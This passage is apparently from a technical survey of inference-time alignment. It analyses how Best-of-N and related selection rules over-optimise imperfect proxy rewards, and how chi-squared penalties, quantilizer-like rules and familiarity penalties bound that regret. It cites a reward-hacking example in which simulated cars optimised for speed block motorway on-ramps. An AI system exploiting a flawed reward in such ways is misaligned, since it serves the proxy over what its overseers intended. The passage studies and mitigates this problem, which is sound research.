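The regret of a selection rule is the expected true reward of a comparison policy, π_c, minus that of the rule. π_c can be any policy one would like to match. If the expected true reward is 0.9 for π_c and 0.7 for the rule, the regret is 0.2.

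A rule that picks from samples cannot match a policy whose responses the reference model almost never writes. The coverage coefficient measures this difficulty:

C = Σ_y π_c(y)² / π_ref(y).

C is the average of the ratio π_c(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π_c, so a smaller C means better coverage. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and π_c returns only those correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. The ratio is then 20 for every response from π_c, so C is 20.

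Huang and colleagues analyse regret using coverage, C, and the average squared error of the proxy under the reference model, ε² = E_ref[(R − R*)²]. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, R_max. They first prove that, for any selection rule and any achievable coverage of at least 16, some combination of proxy, true reward and comparison policy makes the regret at least ε√C/4. More computation cannot remove this regret, because it comes from not knowing the true reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) introduces selection rules that have formal privacy guarantees and still match this lower bound on regret.

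### Why Best-of-N gets worse with many candidates

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the squared error can hurt any policy π:

E_π[|R − R*|] = Σ_y π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y)) · |R(y) − R*(y)| ≤ ε √C_π,

where C_π = Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y). BoN returns no response more than N times as often as the reference model does, so its C_π is at most N. Its average loss from reward errors is therefore at most ε√N.

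For large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that BoN's regret is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + ε√N.

The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as one from π_c. The second rises because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated response. With the best N, the bound is of order ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for any selection rule is of order ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best N is about 100 and the bound for BoN is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for an optimal rule. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where BoN does this badly, so a better proof could not improve the rate.

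A small example shows how the second term arises. Suppose 99% of the reference model's responses have a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.5, while the other 1% have a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward very slightly above 0.5. The root mean squared error is 0.05, and sampling from the reference model gives an expected true reward of 0.495. BoN with N = 100 selects a response with a true reward of 0.5 only if all 100 samples have that reward, which happens 36.6% of the time, so its expected true reward is 0.183.

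BoN does better if no response is much more common under π_c than under π_ref. Let C_∞ be the largest ratio π_c(y)/π_ref(y). With N of about C_∞ log(R_max/ε), BoN's regret is of order ε√C_∞, up to a logarithmic factor. In the example with 5% correct answers, C and C_∞ are both 20, so a well-chosen N makes BoN nearly optimal. C and C_∞ differ when π_c sometimes returns a response that is rare under π_ref. If π_c puts 99% of its probability on responses that make up half of the reference model's output, and 1% on responses that the reference model produces once in 100,000 draws, C is about 12 but C_∞ is 1,000.

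### A penalty that matches squared error

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is also a robustness theorem. The largest loss that an error ΔR with E_ref[ΔR²] ≤ ε² can cause a policy π is exactly ε√C_π. The error that causes this loss is proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y), whereas in the KL case the worst error is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio.

The chi-squared divergence is χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = C_π − 1, so the penalty that matches the squared-error set is ε√(1 + χ²). Huang and colleagues use a penalty without the square root, (β/2)χ². To connect the two, note that for any β > 0

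ε√C_π ≤ βC_π/2 + ε²/(2β),

because the arithmetic mean of two numbers is at least their geometric mean. It follows that

E_π[R*] ≥ E_π[R] − (β/2) χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β/2 − ε²/(2β).

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised objective also maximises this lower bound. Comparing the optimal policy with π_c, and using Cauchy–Schwarz again to replace the proxy reward of π_c with its true reward, limits the regret to

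ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C the total is 2ε√C, which is within a factor of eight of the limit for all rules.

The optimal policy has a simple form:

π_χ(y) = π_ref(y) · max{ 0, (R(y) − λ)/β },

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below λ are never returned. For the three responses in the KL example, β = 0.1 gives λ = 1.42 and probabilities of 0, 0.24 and 0.76, compared with 0.001, 0.069 and 0.930 under the KL penalty.

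A response's weight grows linearly with its score under the chi-squared policy and exponentially under the KL policy, so a few greatly overrated responses affect the chi-squared policy much less. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses follow a standard normal distribution and the proxy scores them perfectly, but one response in a thousand has a true reward of −2 and a score of 10. With β = 1, the KL policy returns these bad responses 93% of the time and has an expected true reward of −1.79. The chi-squared policy returns them 1.1% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.79. Without the bad responses, the expected true reward would be 1.00 for the KL policy and 0.82 for the chi-squared policy.

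The premise is also less sensitive to rare errors and easier to audit. In the earlier example where two very rare errors raised the KL correction from 0.275 to about 959, the mean squared error rises only from 0.1 to 0.111. If 10,000 sampled responses contain no errors and no error can exceed 10, then ε² is at most about 0.03 with 95% confidence, and a policy with C_π = 4 can lose at most 0.35 on average. However, the chi-squared penalty does not help with a single long text y chosen in advance, because a policy that always returns y has C_π = 1/π_ref(y), which is extremely large.

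### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared policy into an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ̂ for which the average of max{0, (R − λ̂)/β} over the pool is 1. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Draw fresh responses one at a time. Accept each with probability max{0, (R − λ̂)/β}/M, where M = (R_max − λ̂)/β.
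4. Return the first accepted response. If none of N draws is accepted, return one more draw without checking it.

Steps 3 and 4 are rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. The average draw has about a 1/M chance of acceptance, so the algorithm needs a few times M draws. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, M is at most about 21. With a KL penalty instead, the same method could need e^20 draws, or nearly 500 million.

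For the same reason, a finite pool approximates the chi-squared policy much better than it approximates the KL policy. In the earlier case where only one draw in a million scores 1, the KL policy almost always returns a response that scores 1, but a pool of 128 draws almost never contains one. The chi-squared policy with the same β of 0.05 returns such a response only 21 times in a million, so its absence from the pool hardly matters.

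The main theorem gives the algorithm the same regret bound as the ideal policy, up to a constant factor, once N exceeds roughly R_max/β times a logarithm. At the best β, regret is of order ε√C and the required N is of order R_max√C/ε. Another theorem shows that any rule using fewer than about 1/ε draws can have regret of order 1/N, so the algorithm's dependence on ε is close to the best possible.

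Huang and colleagues call the algorithm scaling-monotonic because the bound does not get worse as N grows. True performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the bound, but it cannot fall below it.

Their experiments used four reward models on GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice test), and the harder MATH problems. For each prompt, they generated 20,000 responses and drew smaller pools from these. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single sample for Phi-3-Mini, one of the language models. BoN used 8,192 candidates, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β with the same maximum number of candidates.

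| Task and rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, BoN | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| MMLU, BoN | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MMLU, InferenceTimePessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MATH, BoN | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |
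| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |

InferenceTimePessimism was ahead of BoN in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error ranges are clearly separate only for GSM8K with OASST. Even there, it mainly avoided BoN's loss relative to a single sample, since its own gain was within the error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because β was tuned and N was not. Huang and colleagues suspect the differences are small because answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, which makes C and C_∞ coincide and means BoN should do well with a good N.

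### Correlated proxies

Like the KL correction, ε depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, which does not affect BoN's choices. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid this by assuming only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes under normal driving, but maximising it led the controlled cars to block the motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster.

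For a single prompt, their main theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π_ref, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). The difference P − rT has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average under π is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives

E_π[T] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_π[P] − √((1 − r²) χ²(π ‖ π_ref)) ).

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy must be better than the reference model. A higher correlation allows a smaller penalty.

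If β is large enough that the chi-squared policy's threshold excludes no response, the weights are 1 + (R − E_ref[R])/β, and the improvement in true reward is exactly Cov_ref(R, R*)/β. Any positive correlation between R and R* is then enough for an improvement. This is not true of the KL policy, which does far worse than the reference model in the example with one very bad response in a thousand, even though the correlation there is 0.93.

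BoN with N = 2 is a special case of the chi-squared policy. If we replace the scores with their percentiles, from 0 to 1, that policy with β = 1/2 weights each response by twice its percentile, as BoN does when it picks the higher-scoring of two responses. Ignoring ties, the chance that BoN's choice is truly better than another random response is 1/2 + ρ/6, where ρ is the rank correlation between the proxy and true rewards for that prompt. A rank correlation of 0.39 would give 56.5%. For large N, an overall correlation is a poorer guide.

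Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in training, not in sample-based selection. In their language-model task, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so the benefit of using a penalty is much clearer than the benefit of choosing chi-squared over KL.

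### Best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

Sriraman and Block find that best-of-N is nearly optimal when judged by win rate instead of average reward. Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues, so this result partly revises his own earlier conclusion.

Their premise limits the pairwise error, ε_pw. This is the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random responses is better, with a half-weight when only one of them has a tie. The goal is a high win rate against the reference model, and regret is the shortfall in win rate from a comparison policy. They measure coverage by

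E_M = Σ_y max{ 0, π_c(y) − M π_ref(y) },

the part of π_c's probability that exceeds M times the reference probability. If π_c returns correct answers that the reference model produces 5% of the time, E_M is 0.5 for M = 10 and zero for M = 20 or more.

Under these assumptions, BoN's regret is at most of order

N ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_{N/log(1/ε_pw)}.

They also prove a lower bound for every selection rule, and BoN with the best N matches it up to a logarithmic factor. This is consistent with the earlier result that BoN had a suboptimal expected reward on some problems, because those problems involve rare responses with large errors, which have little effect on a win rate. A small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward, so a developer who cares about occasional disasters cannot rely on this theorem.

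The optimality result assumes a well-chosen N, and sampling too many candidates still causes harm. In the example where 1% of responses are worthless but score highest, ε_pw is about 0.02. With N = 100, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1. With N = 5, the pool contains a worthless response only 4.9% of the time.

Sriraman and Block therefore propose a small change to BoN. Draw N responses, keep the top-scoring N/M of them (rounded up), and return one of those at random. With N = 512 and M = 16, the rule picks from the best 32. Its regret is at most of order

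E_M + M ε_pw + 1/N,

so extra candidates no longer weaken the bound. The AI safety literature already had a similar idea, the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016 as a milder alternative to maximising a reward. The rule returns no response more than M times as often as the reference model does, so the squared-error argument applies as well and limits its average loss from reward errors to ε√M at any N.

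Sriraman and Block incorrectly state that the total variation distance between this rule and an exact draw from the top 1/M of the reference distribution is at most 1/N. When N = M = 16, the rule is just BoN, and its choice lies outside the true top sixteenth 35.6% of the time. Raising N to 512 lowers this only to about 7%. The theorem still holds because it relies on a weaker condition, that the two have nearly the same win rate according to the proxy, and that difference is below 1/N.

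In some constructed cases, the chi-squared policy has many times the win-rate regret of the top-1/M policy, even with the best β. Neither policy is better in general, because the chi-squared policy's guarantee is for average reward and the top-1/M policy's is for win rate.

Pairwise preferences may not come from a reward, since people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For this case, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) estimates the preference between every pair of candidates and computes a minimax mixture over the pool. The bound on the mixture's distance from equilibrium is proportional to the preference error times a measure of coverage. The method is one of the few practical rules that solve a minimax problem over the actual candidates, although the opponent is a competing response and not a reward error.

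### Softer and adaptive selection

For rewards between 0 and R_max, Soft Best-of-N also returns no response more than exp(R_max/β) times as often as the reference model does, however large N is. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its loss from reward errors is at most ε times the square root of the smaller of N and exp(R_max/β). For R_max = 1, β = 0.5 and a million candidates, this bound is 2.72ε, compared with 1,000ε for BoN.

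Aminian and colleagues prove regret bounds for Soft Best-of-N at finite N and identify conditions under which its bound is lower than BoN's. Their premise replaces the mean squared error with

β log E_ref[ exp((R − R*)²/β) ],

in the notation used here. A large β gives the mean squared error, and a β near zero gives the largest squared error. Suppose the proxy is wrong by 1 on one response in a thousand. The mean squared error is 0.001, but at β = 0.1 their measure is 0.314. Their comparison policy always returns a response with the highest true reward, which can make coverage very poor for open-ended text. They report that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor.

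Best-of-Tails, the adaptive method of Hsu and colleagues, tries to combine the benefits of both penalties. It uses a family of divergences with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives KL and α = 2 gives chi-squared. For each prompt, the method uses the Hill estimator to measure how closely the top √N scores cluster near the maximum. It moves α towards 2 when many scores are near the maximum and towards 1 when few are. Hsu and colleagues call the first case a heavy tail, but the term describes the proxy's scores, not its errors. They derive the rule from a regret bound with a squared-error premise and a specific model of the score distribution.

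In experiments on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three language models, Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak true reward than the chi-squared rule and avoided BoN's decline at large N. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

Their formula for the chi-squared policy, however, leaves out the threshold. They write the weights as proportional to the score, so β cancels when the weights are rescaled. With the three responses above, these weights return the highest-scoring one 27% of the time. The actual chi-squared policy returns it 76% of the time at β = 0.1 and always when β is below 0.06. The general formula for Best-of-Tails has a similar problem, because it puts the normalising constant outside the power instead of inside. If the experiments used the printed formula for the chi-squared baseline, the missing threshold could explain much of the baseline's early plateau, which Hsu and colleagues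 attribute to pessimism. They acknowledge that the mapping from the Hill estimate to α is a heuristic and that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The rules so far limit how much the overall distribution can change. Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar, a method they call caution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model, which requires prompts but no labels. They then use the network's prediction error on a new response to measure unfamiliarity, and return the candidate with the highest proxy reward minus a multiple of that error.

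The predictor was trained only on GSM8K and tested on three datasets. Each cell shows the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in per cent.

| Dataset | BoN | BoN with the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced over-optimisation on GSM8K, where it improved accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. (The 15.5% gain in the text is the relative difference between the new method's peak accuracy and BoN's final accuracy.) On the other two datasets, ignoring the proxy and returning the most familiar response worked best. As with minimum Bayes risk decoding, familiarity seems to be a useful quality score by itself. This may be partly because the penalty favours responses in the required answer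 format, as Yu and colleagues found.

The theorem covers a simplified setting in which responses are vectors and the true reward is linear. Under strong conditions, caution beats BoN by a margin that grows at least as fast as √log N, and the gap between its reward and the best candidate's becomes negligible relative to the best candidate's reward. For the neural networks in the experiments, there is no proof that the prediction error is large wherever the proxy overrates a response.

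Lowering scores too far can also leave a selection rule unable to choose between candidates. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a rule that scores each response by the lowest reward it gets from any reward function consistent with the training data. In one example, no response is good under every such function, so two candidates both score 0 and the rule has no basis for choosing between them. If each function approved exactly one of the two, picking at random would return a good response half the time.

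### What near-optimal reward per unit of KL means

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a favourable conclusion about BoN by a different route. They show that the KL-optimal policy π* improves the reward it optimises by exactly

β · ( D_KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + D_KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ).

In the three-response example with β = 1, the improvement is 0.055 + 0.054 = 0.109. The improvement can also be written as a covariance under the reference model, so a developer can estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence before training. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β needed more.

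On a summarisation task and a safety task, BoN stayed close to this limit for N up to 10,000, while two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, were well below it. The reward in this comparison is the one being optimised, so the result means that BoN is efficient at raising the proxy, which is good only as long as the proxy tracks the true reward.

If the proxy is imperfect but rewards are bounded, the KL-optimal policy provably loses at most a constant times the root mean squared error. The effect of an error can grow exponentially as β falls. Averaging n reward models reduces the loss at a rate of n^(−1/2) if the models' errors average to zero, which rules out shared biases.

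### Which guarantees cover the program

| Rule and analysis | Premise about the proxy | What the analysis guarantees | Whether it covers the algorithm as run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN, Huang and colleagues | Mean squared error at most ε² | Regret of order C/N + ε√N, ignoring logarithms and R_max | Yes, for large enough N, but the best N depends on unknown quantities |
| BoN, Sriraman and Block | Pairwise error at most ε_pw | Nearly optimal win rate at the best N | Yes, with the same difficulty in choosing N |
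| Random choice from the top 1/M, Sriraman and Block | Pairwise error at most ε_pw | A bound on win-rate regret that does not worsen with N | Yes, for a given M |
| InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues | Mean squared error at most ε² | Regret of order ε√C at the best β | Not exactly, because the experiments reused samples and sometimes returned BoN's choice |
| Chi-squared penalty in training, Laidlaw and colleagues | Positive correlation r | A lower bound on improvement over the reference policy | The inequality covers any policy, but the program only estimates the penalty |
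| Soft Best-of-N, Aminian and colleagues | Bounded exponential average of squared errors | An upper bound on regret at finite N | Yes, for a given β |
| Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues | Squared error, plus a model of the score distribution | A regret bound that motivates the choice of α | No, because α comes from a noisy estimate and a heuristic formula |
| Caution, Yu and colleagues | Linear rewards and other strong conditions | A growing advantage over BoN | No, because the experiments used neural networks |
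| KL-optimal policy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Bounded rewards and a small mean squared error | A loss proportional to the root mean squared error | No, because it concerns the ideal policy |

The hardest quantity to supply is β. For InferenceTimePessimism the best value is about ε/√C, and both ε and C depend on the prompt and on the unknown true reward. If β is ten times too large or too small, the regret bound derived above rises from 2ε√C to about 6ε√C. That increase is tolerable, but nobody can compute the bound's value without knowing ε and C. Tuning β on problems with known answers avoids this difficulty only if the proxy errs in a similar way on new prompts.

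The estimated threshold λ̂ is less of a concern, because Huang and colleagues prove that it is accurate enough once N is somewhat larger than R_max/β. Their proof uses separate samples for the threshold and the rejection step, but their experiments used the same samples for both.

In the experiments behind their scaling curves, the program also returned BoN's choice, rather than an unchecked draw, when rejection sampling accepted nothing. With N = 128, this happens about 0.2% of the time for M = 21 and about 53% of the time for M = 200. With a small β, the program can therefore often fall back on BoN, whose over-optimisation it was meant to prevent.

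A simpler version would avoid both problems by computing λ̂ and then returning candidate Y_i from the same pool with probability max{0, (R(Y_i) − λ̂)/β}/N. These probabilities add up to 1 and maximise the chi-squared-penalised objective within the pool. The data-processing argument used earlier for Soft Best-of-N also works for chi-squared, so for every N the expected true reward is at least the average value of that objective minus (β/2 + ε²/(2β)). This version needs no rejection step, fallback or R_max, but the developer still has to choose β and find a credible upper bound on ε.
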